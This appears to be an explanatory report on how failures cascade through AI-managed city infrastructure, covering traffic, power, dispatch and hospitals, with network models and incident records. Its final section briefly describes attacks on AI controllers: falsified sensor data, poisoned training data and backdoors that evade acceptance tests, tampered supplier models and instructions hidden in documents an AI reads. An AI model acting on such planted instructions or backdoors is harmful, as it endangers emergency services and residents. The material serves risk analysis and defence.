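# Cascading failures in AI-managed city infrastructure: how malfunction or attack can disrupt traffic, emergency services and hospitals

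## What AI does in a city's infrastructure and what a cascade is

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose loss quickly endangers life or essential services, such as electricity, water, communications, transport and health care. These systems depend on each other. A hospital needs electricity for its ventilators and open roads for its ambulances, the roads need electricity for their signals, and the electricity company needs roads and telephones to get repair crews to a fault. Engineers call one system's need for another's output a dependency, whether that output is power, data, access by road or staff time. A cascade occurs when a failure in one system causes a failure in another.

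Over the past decade, cities have put artificial intelligence (AI) into many of their infrastructure systems. It times traffic signals, drives taxis, sorts telephone calls, forecasts electricity demand and predicts when hospital beds will become free. It usually works, but it also adds places where failures can start and ways for failures elsewhere to spread.

### Controllers and advisers

An AI controller is an AI system whose output changes a physical or operational process without a person approving each action. Advisory AI recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. A controller's errors take effect immediately. A person reviewing advisory AI's recommendations can catch errors before they take effect, but may miss them when tired or hurried.

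An AI controller times the traffic signals in Hangzhou, a city of about 12 million in eastern China. Cameras supply live traffic data and software changes the lights in response, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020). A system in Shanghai raises congestion alerts within 5 to 10 seconds. Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) puts the accuracy of the alerts at 96.7 per cent and reports a plan to cover 1,800 junctions by the end of October. These alerts are advisory as long as an operator decides how to respond. "AI" in this field covers a wide range of software, and much of it is fairly conventional. Researchers had built many signal controllers with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, but nobody had deployed one as of June 2024, according to Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024)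 at Tsinghua University.

AI directly controls a driverless taxi, with software steering, braking and picking the route. Taxi operators also employ remote assistance staff, who provide guidance when the software cannot interpret the scene in front of the vehicle.

Emergency call centres use both advisory AI and AI controllers. Their central tool is computer-aided dispatch, the software that records emergency calls and assigns ambulances, fire engines and police to them. AI that transcribes a call, translates it or suggests a category to the call-taker is advisory. A voice system that answers a non-emergency line and routes each call by itself is a controller, even though it operates no physical equipment.

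Load forecasting predicts how much electricity a city will draw over the coming hours or days, so that grid operators can arrange enough generation. The forecast is advisory when an engineer uses it to plan, and part of a controller when it feeds directly into software that switches batteries or shifts demand. *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a report for the United Nations agency UN-Habitat, mentions both uses in a single sentence on Chinese energy platforms.

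In hospitals, patient-flow software predicts how many people will arrive, who is likely to need a bed and who may soon go home. Staff then assign the beds, so this is normally advisory AI. But if a bad forecast leaves the emergency department full, the hospital may resort to ambulance diversion, sending ambulances to other hospitals because the nearest cannot take them.

### City brains and cognitive cities

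A city brain is a platform that joins functions like these by collecting data from many departments and sending commands or recommendations back to them. Most later projects refer to Hangzhou's City Brain, which Alibaba and the city government launched in 2016. A 2020 city ordinance defines it as digital infrastructure with a central system, a "digital cockpit" (dashboards for officials) and a set of applications. Wang and colleagues report that more than 50 departments feed data into it.

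*Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city*, by the geographers Caprotti and Liu (2020), gives the best outside description of the system. It draws on interviews in 2018 with executives at Alibaba and other technology companies, city officials and two taxi drivers. The 2018 version covered 420 square kilometres in three districts, with 3,500 cameras and 1,300 traffic lights, or about a quarter of the crossroads there. It could set a run of green lights for emergency vehicles. It also directed about 200 traffic police officers to incidents through smartphone alerts, without a human dispatcher. Because one platform timed the signals, deployed the police and cleared the way for ambulances, a fault in it could disrupt both the traffic lights and the services a city relies on when those lights fail.

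The platform's error rate matters for the same reason. City Brain reported more than 2,500 incidents a day at a stated accuracy of 95 per cent. If that figure is the share of reports that were correct, around 125 a day were wrong, and each wrong report could take an officer away from a real incident. One of the taxi drivers complained that the cameras could mistake walking round the car for rudeness to passengers, which carried a penalty of three licence points and a 100-yuan fine. This is only one driver's account, but it describes a penalty issued automatically, without anyone checking the picture first.

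Most of the evidence that City Brain works comes from the people who built it. Alibaba announced in 2017 that average speeds had risen by 15.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues report that Hangzhou's congestion index hardly changed while the number of cars grew by 65 per cent, and that the time police needed to reach and clear an accident fell from about 20 minutes to under 5. Jian Wang, the principal author, founded Alibaba Cloud and was City Brain's chief architect. Caprotti and Liu object that the company's measures concern speed and efficiency over days or weeks and leave out wider effects on the city. None of these figures covers a day when the platform failed, which limits their use for studying cascades.

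Sales material also tends to overstate what has been installed. Alibaba Cloud's product page, *City Brain*, describes real-time optimisation of traffic lights "throughout the city", which is far more than a quarter of the crossroads in three districts. The recent additions in Hangzhou are mostly modest. The city launched City Brain 3.0 in March 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) mainly describes assistants that guide residents through household registration or medical insurance, along with monitoring tools that issue risk alerts. (Hangzhou had already called a June 2020 upgrade 3.0, so version numbers are a poor guide to progress.) In May 2026 the city stationed 15 robots at downtown junctions to manage cyclists and pedestrians and to assist human officers (Xinhua, 2026).

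The "cognitive city" operating system is still a proposal, not a product in use. PwC's *Empowering the future of cities through a cognitive city operating system* (2025) describes software that would unite a city's data and automate work across departments. Mobility data could then inform health care planning, and traffic data could help emergency crews arrive sooner. PwC counts Hangzhou among the existing forerunners, but it also asks governments and companies to "further develop the idea".

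John Rossant, whose company CoMotion runs conferences on urban mobility, predicts "sentient cities" that will detect cascading traffic failures hours ahead and adjust signals across a whole metropolis, but he names no city where this has happened. He concedes that the previous wave of smart-city projects disappointed. Columbus, Ohio, won a $40 million federal prize to become a smart city, but by 2020 its systems still did not work together. Saudi Arabia's NEOM development, which includes the planned linear city called The Line, is also behind schedule. Semafor's *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* reports that the developers now expect at most 100,000 residents in NEOM by 2030, while executives once spoke of 1.5 million.

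A growing number of separate AI systems control or advise on parts of a city's infrastructure, but no integrated system runs a whole city yet. Some of these separate systems share data, a supplier or a platform, which is enough for failures to spread between them.

### Cascades and common causes

The usual definition of a cascade goes back to *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). A disruption in one infrastructure causes a component to fail in a second, and that failure then disrupts the second infrastructure. Electricity engineers often use the term more narrowly, for the uncontrolled loss of one element after another within a single grid. CIPedia's glossary entry *Cascading Failure* gives both definitions. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* treats the two kinds of failure as stages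 of the same event. The loss of a few grid components can grow into a blackout, which can then cause failures in transport, communications and water supply. Each failure weakens what remains and makes the next one more likely, and mathematical models can describe that growth.

Several systems can also fail together because they share a fault or a supplier, without one causing another to fail. This is called a common-cause failure.

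In a cascade, one failure causes another. If the signals fail at a junction outside a hospital, traffic backs up and ambulances take twice as long to get through. Each crew then makes fewer trips, and patients across the city wait longer. In a common-cause failure, a single event causes several failures directly. For example, a burst water main might flood both the signal cabinet and the electrical room in the hospital's basement. Both would fail within minutes, but the signal failure would not have affected the hospital's wiring. If the hospital would still have been in trouble with the signals working, the failure is common-cause. The distinction determines what will help, because a police officer directing traffic can break the cascade but can't do anything about the flooded electrical room.

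Real disasters usually combine common-cause failures with cascades. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, flooding cut the cable links of more than 2,000 mobile-phone sites and the power of nearly 1,500 others, according to the Places Journal essay *Smart Cities*. The storm was a common cause of damage to cables and power lines. When an undamaged site stopped working because it had lost power, that was a cascade, usually a delayed one because most sites had about four hours of battery power.

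An overloaded system can also disrupt the systems connected to it, even if nothing has broken. Utilisation is the work arriving per minute divided by the work that staff or machines can finish per minute. When it is above 1, the queue keeps growing. A call centre that can handle ten calls a minute but receives twelve has a utilisation of 1.2. After half an hour, 60 callers are waiting, even though every telephone works.

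Designers have several defences. A safe state is the condition a system is designed to enter when it cannot operate normally, such as flashing red signals or a stopped vehicle. A fallback is a simpler way of working, automatic or manual, that replaces the failed system, such as paper forms in a hospital. Runtime assurance adds a simple, verified monitor that can override a complex controller near a safety limit. These defences protect the system they belong to but may not protect other systems around it. For example, a stopped car is safe for its passengers but can still block a fire engine.

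### Four kinds of dependency

Rinaldi and colleagues sorted interdependencies, or two-way links between infrastructures, into four classes that researchers still use. Petit and Lewis (2015), of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, reserve that term for two-way links and call a one-way link a dependency. Many of the links that matter to emergency services are one-way, such as an ambulance's dependence on working traffic signals.

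A system has a physical dependency on another when it needs the other's material output. In the extracts that Penn State World Campus reprints for a course on health care systems, the original example is a railway and a coal-fired power station that each supply something the other needs. A city hospital depends physically on the water mains and the grid.

A system has a cyber dependency when it needs information that arrives over a network. Rinaldi and colleagues cite the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite, which cut off service to most pagers in the United States, including many doctors' pagers. The dependencies that AI adds are mainly of this kind. A traffic signal on a fixed timer needs little besides electricity, but one controlled by City Brain also needs cameras, a data link and a distant computer, and losing any of them can degrade the signal unless it has a good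 fallback. The data link connects to the city's operational technology, meaning the computers that sense and control physical equipment, as distinct from office systems.

Infrastructure systems have a geographic dependency when they are so close together that one event can damage both. For example, if a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, an impact on the bridge can cut both. "Dependency" is a poor name for this, because neither system needs the other's output, and the result is typically a common-cause failure.

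Logical dependency covers the remaining links, most of which pass through human decisions. In the original example, cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the motorways and causes congestion. Places Journal describes a 2012 case in which a software bug caused Placer County, California, to summon 1,200 people for jury duty on the same day, which jammed an interstate highway. Near Changhai Hospital in Shanghai, the city's traffic AI traced congestion on the road outside to the hospital's full car park. An inventory of pipes and data links would miss that connection because it runs through drivers' choices, which is a reason to expect surprises even in a well-documented city.

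### Origin, carrier or no known role

Not every incident in a city that uses AI involves AI, so this report uses three labels to distinguish the cases. "AI as origin" means that AI started the failure, as when a signal controller misinterprets camera images and keeps a main road on red. "AI as carrier" means that AI passed on or worsened a failure that began elsewhere, as when driverless taxis stalled at junctions where the traffic lights were out during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025. "No known AI role" means that AI is not known to have played a part, though a later investigation can change this label.

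The labels matter because claims about how a failure starts are separate from claims about how it spreads. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues, in discussing human extinction, that an initiating failure and its propagation each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one does not establish the other. The same rule applies to city infrastructure. Proof that a signal controller can malfunction is not proof that patients would die as a result, and a blackout that closed a hospital is evidence about AI only if AI had some part in it.

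Many of the failures that writers cite as warnings about intelligent cities involved no known AI. The essay in Places Journal draws on the jury summonses, the phone masts and San Francisco's BART railway, where a bug in the control software shut down the whole system three times in 72 hours in 2006. All are labelled "no known AI role", but they remain useful because an AI controller in the same position would be connected to the same systems and have the same dependencies. The BART case also shows that remedies can introduce risks. Staff immediately began building a backup to speed recovery from the next software failure, and their work on it contributed to a hardware fault that caused the longest delay.

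## How a failure passes from one network to another

A failure in one network can spread to a second when the second loses something it needs, takes on load the first has dropped, or receives more work than it can finish. Simple mathematical models exist for all three cases. Their estimates of how much damage a city can absorb differ widely, and some models fit the records of real incidents better than others.

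### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, by the physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), presents the best-known model. In its example, the stations in a power network need computers in a communication network to control them, and those computers need electricity from the stations. Each station or computer is a node, linked to other nodes in its own network and paired with one node in the other network. Neither node in a pair can work without the other.

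To work, a node must also belong to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The model counts a node outside that cluster as failed even if nothing has damaged it, much as a telephone exchange is of little use once it has lost contact with all the others. The cascade runs in stages:

1. A random share of the nodes in network A fails, and their partners in network B fail with them.
2. The losses break A into pieces. Every node outside A's largest piece fails, and so does its partner in B.
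3. B has different links from A, so these losses break it up in a different way. Every node outside B's largest piece fails and takes its partner in A with it.
4. The damage returns to A, and the process repeats until a stage removes nothing more.

How much survives depends on the average number of links per node, which network scientists call the mean degree, k. Let p be the share of nodes that escape the initial damage and P the share still working at the end. If the links are random, then

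P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

Here exp(−kP) is the probability that a node has no link to the surviving cluster. A node survives only if it escapes the initial damage, has at least one link to the cluster in its own network, and has a partner with at least one link to the cluster in the other. The bracket is squared because both the node and its partner need such a link. For a single network, the equation is the same without the square.

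To find the collapse threshold, substitute u for kP, which turns the equation into kp = u/(1 − exp(−u))². The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at u = 1.2564. If kp is below that minimum, no surviving cluster can satisfy the equation, so everything fails. The threshold is therefore p = 2.4554/k, and at that point a share of 1.2564/k is still working. For a single network, the right-hand side is u/(1 − exp(−u)), which approaches its lower limit of 1 as u approaches zero. The threshold is therefore p = 1/k, and the surviving cluster shrinks gradually to nothing instead of collapsing from a substantial size.

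With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until random damage has removed 75 per cent of its nodes, but two coupled networks collapse after a loss of about 39 per cent. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31 per cent to zero.

A cascade can seem to be ending when it is heading for total collapse. If 35 per cent of the nodes fail at the start, the cascade stops with about 46 per cent still working. If 40 per cent fail, the working share drops to 53 per cent after the first stage and then to 43, 39, 36, 34 and 33. Each loss is smaller than the last, but then the losses grow again, and at about the fifteenth stage no nodes are still working. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that this slow middle period is a chance to stop the cascade with few resources.

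Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, help a single network withstand random damage because it rarely hits them. They become a weakness when two networks depend on each other. In Buldyrev's model, a hub's partner in the other network may have only one or two links, and the hub fails as soon as that partner becomes isolated. A mobile network's main switching centre would be in this position if it drew its power from one minor substation.

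Real networks are rarely coupled as tightly as those in the model. Some nodes have no partner, and others can draw on several, like a hospital with two electricity feeds and its own generator. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025) cites work in which weaker coupling turned the sudden collapse into a gradual decline. In the model, the failure of a single node leads to total collapse only when the networks are already very close to the threshold. The model therefore doesn't support the unqualified warning in *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, which cites Buldyrev and colleagues and says that the failure of a single power node can end in the total collapse of both grid and communications. Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev, say that such models demonstrate possible mechanisms and do not predict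 the behaviour of any particular system.

### Load that moves elsewhere

When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines. Buldyrev's model leaves this out because its nodes carry no load. In the simplest overload model that Valdez and colleagues describe, each component can carry up to (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. A component whose load exceeds this limit also fails, and its load moves to others.

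Suppose six identical power lines supply a district. Each carries 100 megawatts and can carry 120. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) describes this 20 per cent margin as typical in simulations of cascading failures. If one line fails, the other five carry 120 megawatts each, which is their limit. If a second fails, the remaining four would have to carry 150 each, and all of them trip. With only five lines at the start, the first failure would have been enough to trip the rest, because four lines would have had to carry 125 megawatts each.

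A real grid has thousands of unequal lines, so engineers use repeated calculations to simulate how a failure spreads. They match generation to demand, calculate the flow on every line from the laws of electricity, remove the overloaded lines and repeat until no line is over its limit. Electricity spreads over every parallel path, so the next line to fail may be far from the last, and a map of neighbouring components is a poor guide to where an overload will go next. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) report in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* that in the 1996 blackout in the western United States (no known AI role), many outages that occurred close together in time were hundreds of miles apart.

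Grid operators must run their systems so that the loss of any one component cannot start a cascade, a requirement known as N-1 security. Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, studied what happens when two or three components fail together. Their model of the Polish grid has 2,896 lines and transformers, which make about 4.2 million pairs. Only 540 of those pairs caused a cascading blackout, defined as the loss of at least 5 per cent of demand, so two unrelated faults are very unlikely to cause one.

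The components in a dangerous pair tend to be much closer together than those in a harmless one. Storms and attacks also tend to damage things that are close together, so they are far more likely to hit a dangerous pair than random failures are. The locations in the Polish model were partly guesswork, but Clarfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger synthetic model of the western United States with a more realistic layout.

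Overload cascades also depend on the order of events, unlike cascades in Buldyrev's model, where the first failures determine the final damage. The outcome can change depending on whether overloaded lines trip one at a time or all at once, and on whether an operator cuts some demand between failures. Operators can only intervene this way if they know what is happening. In the August 2003 blackout, in which AI had no known role, trees brought down transmission lines in Ohio, and poor monitoring left operators unaware of it. More lines and generators tripped over the next hour. The final cascade then took less than five minutes and left 50 million people in North America without power, as Parandehgheibi and colleagues recount.

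### Work that arrives too fast

An overloaded power line trips, but an overloaded hospital laboratory keeps working and falls behind. The quantity to watch is utilisation:

ρ = λ/μ

where λ is the rate at which work arrives and μ the rate at which the service can finish it. When ρ is above 1, the backlog after t minutes is (λ − μ)t.

If a laboratory can test 60 blood samples an hour, or one a minute, and 63 arrive each hour, its utilisation is 1.05. Hardly anyone would notice the three samples left over after the first hour. After eight hours, 24 samples are waiting, and a new one waits 24 minutes before testing starts.

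Recovery can take much longer than the fault when a service has little spare capacity. Suppose that the laboratory normally receives 57 samples an hour and can process 60, a utilisation of 0.95. If a computer fault cuts its capacity to 45 for two hours, the backlog reaches 24 samples. Afterwards the laboratory can process only three more samples an hour than it receives, so it needs another eight hours to catch up. If it normally received 45 samples an hour, the same fault would cause no lasting backlog.

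Queues also lengthen before utilisation reaches 1, because work does not arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrival and service times, the average number of jobs waiting or in progress at utilisation ρ is ρ/(1 − ρ), which gives four jobs at 0.8, nine at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. A service that runs close to its limit is therefore fragile when a neighbouring system fails.

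A failure elsewhere can push utilisation up by reducing μ, often because staff fall back on paper forms and work more slowly than the software they replace. It can also raise λ by changing what people do. When the trains stop, for instance, passengers turn to cars and telephones, and those networks become busier. This link through people's behaviour is a logical dependency in Rinaldi's sense. *Human Initiated Cascading Failures in Societal Infrastructures* argues that most cascade research has concentrated on physical connections.

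### Whether coupling helps or harms

In Buldyrev's model, coupling two networks always makes them more fragile, because a node gains nothing from its partner and fails when its partner fails. But a power grid does benefit from its communication network, which lets a control centre detect an overload and cut some demand before more lines trip.

Korkali and colleagues included that benefit in a 2,383-node simulation of the Polish grid. They added a communication network with almost the same layout and varied the share of grid nodes connected to it from none to all. In the main comparison, a random 5 per cent of grid nodes failed at the start, and overloads then spread for up to 30 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the control centre read the flows it could still monitor and calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines. The researchers ran 1,000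 random failures for each setting and counted how often the grid still served at least half its original demand.

They tried three versions, called Ideal, Intermediate and Vulnerable, and ran Buldyrev's model on the same networks. More coupling made the grid steadily more robust in the Ideal and Intermediate versions, but steadily more fragile in the Vulnerable version and Buldyrev's model.

| Model | When a grid node loses power | When a communication node fails | Effect of coupling |
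|---|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues | Its communication partner fails at once | Its grid partner fails at once | Harmful |
| Korkali and colleagues, Vulnerable | Its partner may fail; the more local demand is lost, the likelier this is | Generation and demand at the grid node shut down at once | Harmful |
| Korkali and colleagues, Intermediate | Same as in Vulnerable | The grid node keeps running, but the control centre can't see or adjust it | Helpful |
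| Korkali and colleagues, Ideal | Its partner keeps working on batteries | Does not arise | Helpful |
| Parandehgheibi and colleagues | Its partner fails if it receives too little power | The grid node fails | Harmful |

The outcome depends on the assumption about what happens to a grid node when it loses communication. The Vulnerable and Intermediate versions differ only on this point and have the same grid, electrical laws and control centre. If the node shuts down, every new connection gives it another way to fail. If it keeps running under local control, it loses only the help the control centre could have given.

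Coupling was still very damaging in simulations by Parandehgheibi and colleagues, who also calculated realistic electrical flows but assumed that a grid node fails without communication. Cutting demand to relieve overloaded lines did not save the system if more than about 10 per cent of it had failed at the start, because the cuts also reduced power to the communication equipment. They then designed a control method that keeps the surviving communication nodes supplied while it cuts demand elsewhere, which stops the cascade in a single stage. In one of their tests, the communication equipment needed only one ten-thousandth of the grid's total load, so protecting it should take very little power away from customers.

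Korkali and colleagues call the Vulnerable version unrealistic, since substations' communication equipment almost always has batteries and the grid's basic controls work from local measurements. That is probably right for ordinary conditions. But Parandehgheibi and colleagues are considering a grid under severe stress, where a generator that has lost contact with its controller can't follow rapid changes in frequency, and protective equipment disconnects it. The Intermediate version covers only 30 minutes, while many batteries last for hours, so it offers little guidance on a blackout that lasts all day, when the batteries run down and the grid nodes lose their connections. According to *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*, grid simulations can approximate only some of the ways cascades spread, and researchers are only beginning to check the simulations against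 real blackouts.

The two camps also disagree about the blackout in Italy in September 2003, in which AI had no known role. The grid failure cut power to communication networks. Valdez and colleagues cite it as a case in which the failure of other networks accelerated the failure of the grid. Korkali and colleagues say the communication failures prolonged the blackout by hampering repairs, which they distinguish from spreading it to a wider area. Their account resembles what *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) classes as an escalating failure, in which trouble in one infrastructure makes a failure in another more severe or slower to repair. A longer blackout can be as dangerous as a wider one when a hospital is running out of generator fuel.

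Recent simulations tend to show failures spreading only to a limited extent. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) used records of real outages to set up four scenarios. The number of communication failures generally grew in proportion to the area damaged, and the main network did not suffer a runaway collapse. This result depends on the modellers' rules. For example, each substation's network gateway failed exactly as often as the server beside it because the model made one depend on the other. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) uses the same underlying model, in which equipment can work, fail or run at reduced capacity. The paper warns that maps of connections alone can mislead.

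The risk that a data link adds to any other city system also depends on what the system does when the link fails. A traffic signal that switches to a fixed timer when it loses its link behaves like a node in the Intermediate version, and one that goes dark behaves like a node in the Vulnerable version. Korkali and colleagues recommend batteries for the signals on critical roads, as a fairly cheap way to keep a power failure from disrupting traffic.

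### What incident records contain

News reports provide the broadest record of how real failures spread. In *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2009) analysed the European cases in a database of more than 2,375 serious infrastructure incidents worldwide, compiled from media reports. They found that fewer sectors started cascades than many models had suggested. The reports hardly ever described two infrastructures damaging each other in turn, which is the central mechanism in Buldyrev's model.

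In a second analysis of news reports, *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, the same five researchers (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that it is not rare for a failure to spread from one sector to another, but that most of these cascades stop quickly. The cascades followed a small number of one-way paths, centred on energy and telecommunications. Experts surveyed by German researchers also ranked electricity near the top. *Systemic criticality* combines their answers with a map of the links between sectors and gives electricity about 80 times the cascade potential of domestic shipping, though this figure reflects expert judgement rather than a count of incidents.

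News reports are better evidence that one-way cascades happen than that two-way cascades don't. Journalists notice when a blackout cuts off phone service, but they are much less likely to learn that the outage then delayed a repair crew, or that a control room spent an hour without data from its substations. Both studies also predate most of the AI that cities have installed, and new data links may have created paths for failures that didn't exist at the time.

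Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight, but that doesn't necessarily follow. Even if most cascades stop quickly, the few that continue may do most of the harm, so the typical cascade may be a poor guide for regulators. Valdez and colleagues note that the sizes of real blackouts roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

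European telecommunications data show the same imbalance. National authorities reported 188 significant incidents in 2024, according to *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025). None of the incidents is known to have involved AI. They caused the loss of 1,743 million user hours (the number of users affected multiplied by the hours they were without service). Eight incidents involving floods accounted for 318 million of those hours.

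Many of these failures began outside the telecommunications network. Operators attributed 65 of the 188 to third parties, but a third party may be another telecommunications company, so this figure does not count only cascades between sectors. Power cuts are easier to trace, and accounted for 160 million of the 548 million lost user hours that the agency attributes to system failures. Power supplies were also affected in 44 per cent of the 25 incidents with natural causes. The true share of cascades is hard to work out because the agency classifies each incident by its first cause. If a storm cuts the power and telephones stop working once their batteries run out, the agency records the outage under natural phenomena.

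In Portugal, telecommunications incidents rose by 6 per cent in 2025, and failures by outside suppliers were one of the two main causes, alongside accidents and natural phenomena, according to lisboeta.news' *Anacom says security incidents increased by 6% in 2025* (2026). Financial firms in the European Union reported more than 3,000 major computer and network incidents in the same year, and Global Relay's *ICT risk increasingly borderless* also highlights outside suppliers as a source. When several firms use the same supplier, such incidents may be common-cause failures rather than cascades.

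*A scoping review of internal hospital crises and disasters in the Netherlands* covers 2000 to 2020 and classes nearly a third of the crises as cascades. The hospitals could usually cope with a single failure. If the mains failed, the emergency generator started and work continued. The danger came when something else also went wrong, such as a short circuit that disabled the emergency supply. Power cuts often brought down computer networks too, and equipment faults sometimes led to fires or leaks of hazardous material. Because the review looked only at events that had already become crises, it can't show how often a generator started as planned and prevented one.

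## How AI systems that run infrastructure malfunction or are attacked

An AI system can start a cascading failure even when all its hardware works. It turns measurements into actions in a series of steps, and each step can fail in its own way.

When an AI controller times the signals at a junction, cameras count vehicles and a network carries the counts to a computer. A model fitted to past or simulated traffic estimates how the queues will grow. The software then picks the signal plan that best meets an objective, such as the lowest total waiting time, and sends it to the signal cabinet. Drivers respond, the queues change and the cameras count again. An assistant based on a language model goes through similar steps, but it also reads documents, and it only gives advice unless it is connected to tools that let it act.

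Accidents and attacks can enter at the same points:

| Step | Accidental fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and sending data | Readings are missing, late or frozen | Falsify the readings |
| Training the model | The training data leave out conditions that later occur | Poison the training data or tamper with a supplier's model |
| Choosing an action | The objective leaves out something the city needs | Hide instructions in documents that the AI reads |
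| Acting alongside other systems | Controllers reinforce each other's errors, or protective systems disconnect too much | Trick a protective system into disconnecting a healthy service |
| Running on the city's network | Servers or links fail | Lock the servers with ransomware |

### Faults that need no attacker

A failed traffic camera can produce the same data as an empty road. If the camera at a hospital exit stops sending and the software records the gap as a count of zero, the controller registers no waiting vehicles and may not give that exit a green light. Frozen readings are harder to detect because the numbers remain plausible. Suppose the reading freezes when 20 cars a minute are arriving and the controller allows enough green time for 24. If traffic then rises to 30 a minute, the queue grows by six cars a minute and reaches 60 after ten minutes. Utilisation, the ratio of arrivals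 to capacity, is now 1.25, but the controller still calculates it as 0.83.

Even with good data, an AI system can fail if its model takes too long to process them. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of inspection software that runs more slowly than the production line, so that defective products may pass unchecked. A city's camera system would have the same problem if a storm caused more incidents than its computers could process in time.

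Models tend to be least reliable in conditions missing from their training data. Developers usually train reinforcement-learning controllers in simulation, but simulations never match reality perfectly, as Chigullapally and colleagues point out. A robotic arm that works flawlessly in simulation may misjudge its grip on a real factory floor. In a city, the unfamiliar conditions are often emergencies. A demand forecast that is good on 361 days of the year is very accurate on average, but the four bad days may fall during storms and heatwaves, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

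Conditions can also change slowly, which engineers call drift. A forecast that developers fitted before thousands of households bought heat pumps will become increasingly inaccurate on cold evenings. Rob Demain, who runs the security company e2e-assure, warns in an article on the news site CybersecAsia that drift in operational technology could lead to unsafe decisions if AI recommendations override established manual checks.

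AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can turn a small early mistake into a large one. Xing and Lin (2025) note in *Looking Forward* that such errors can build up without the user noticing. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without a mistake, assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them.

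A controller can also do exactly what its developers asked and still cause harm. If its objective is to minimise the total waiting time of all vehicles, an ambulance counts as one vehicle. Suppose letting a lone ambulance out of a side road would delay 30 cars on the main road by 20 seconds each. That would add 600 vehicle-seconds of waiting, while holding the ambulance for a minute would add only 60. The ambulance waits unless the developers have made it count for more than ten cars. Many cities avoid this with a separate priority rule for emergency vehicles, but a rule only covers cases that somebody thought of. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, calls this an alignment failure: the system pursues its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the operator intended.

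Several AI systems can also produce a bad result together when each behaves as intended. Xing and Lin put this down to agents that act on local goals and information while changing an environment they share. Imagine two parallel roads. After a small delay on the first, navigation software moves 100 cars to the second. The signal controller responds to the longer queue there by giving the second road more green time at the expense of the first. The first road gets slower, so the navigation software moves more cars. If every car moved causes g more to move in the next round, and g is below 1, the total is

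100/(1 − g)

That gives 200 cars when g is 0.5 and 1,000 when it is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the shift continues until something else stops it, such as a jam on the second road. Neither program has a fault, so testing each one alone would not reveal the problem.

Protective systems limit damage by disconnecting parts of the infrastructure, but they can make a disturbance worse if they disconnect parts that are working properly or disconnect too much at once. Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, gives the example of a misconfigured model that misclassifies ordinary electricity demand as instability and cuts off customers across whole regions. Even a smaller false alarm can be dangerous. In the earlier example of six power lines, disconnecting one by mistake would use up all the spare capacity of the other five.

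People make the same trade-off when they shut a system down as a precaution. In 2021, ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company. AI had no known role in the incident. CybersecAsia reports that operators stopped the pipeline themselves while they assessed whether the attack might spread to its controls. The stoppage disrupted fuel supplies along the US East Coast.

### Attacks on data, models and documents

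An attacker who controls a sensor or its data link can deliberately cause the same faults, using false readings plausible enough to pass simple checks. Researchers have demonstrated this against traffic signals in experiments. A sensible defence is to compare sources that an attacker would have to falsify separately. For example, either the camera data or the mobile network data is wrong if the cameras show an empty road where the network detects 300 moving phones.

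Poisoning happens while developers are still training the model. The attacker adds malicious examples to the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden response that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. For example, an alarm system might learn to treat one kind of intrusion as harmless. Thapa and colleagues warn that a model with a backdoor can still pass its acceptance tests if the test data do not contain the trigger.

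Cities buy most of their software, so attackers can also go through a supplier. One tampered model or update may affect every customer that installs it, which is a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. Digital signatures can prove where a model came from and that nobody has altered it since, but Thapa and colleagues point out that signatures do not prove the model behaves safely. The researchers add that tools for listing the AI components in a system are still immature, so an operator may not know whether it has the affected model.

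In November 2026, a possible cyberattack took down Valcour, a dispatch system that several Vermont agencies get from the same supplier. AI had no known role in the incident. According to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026), several police departments lost online reporting and dispatchers switched to backup procedures, which did not depend on the supplier. Officials said 911 was unaffected.

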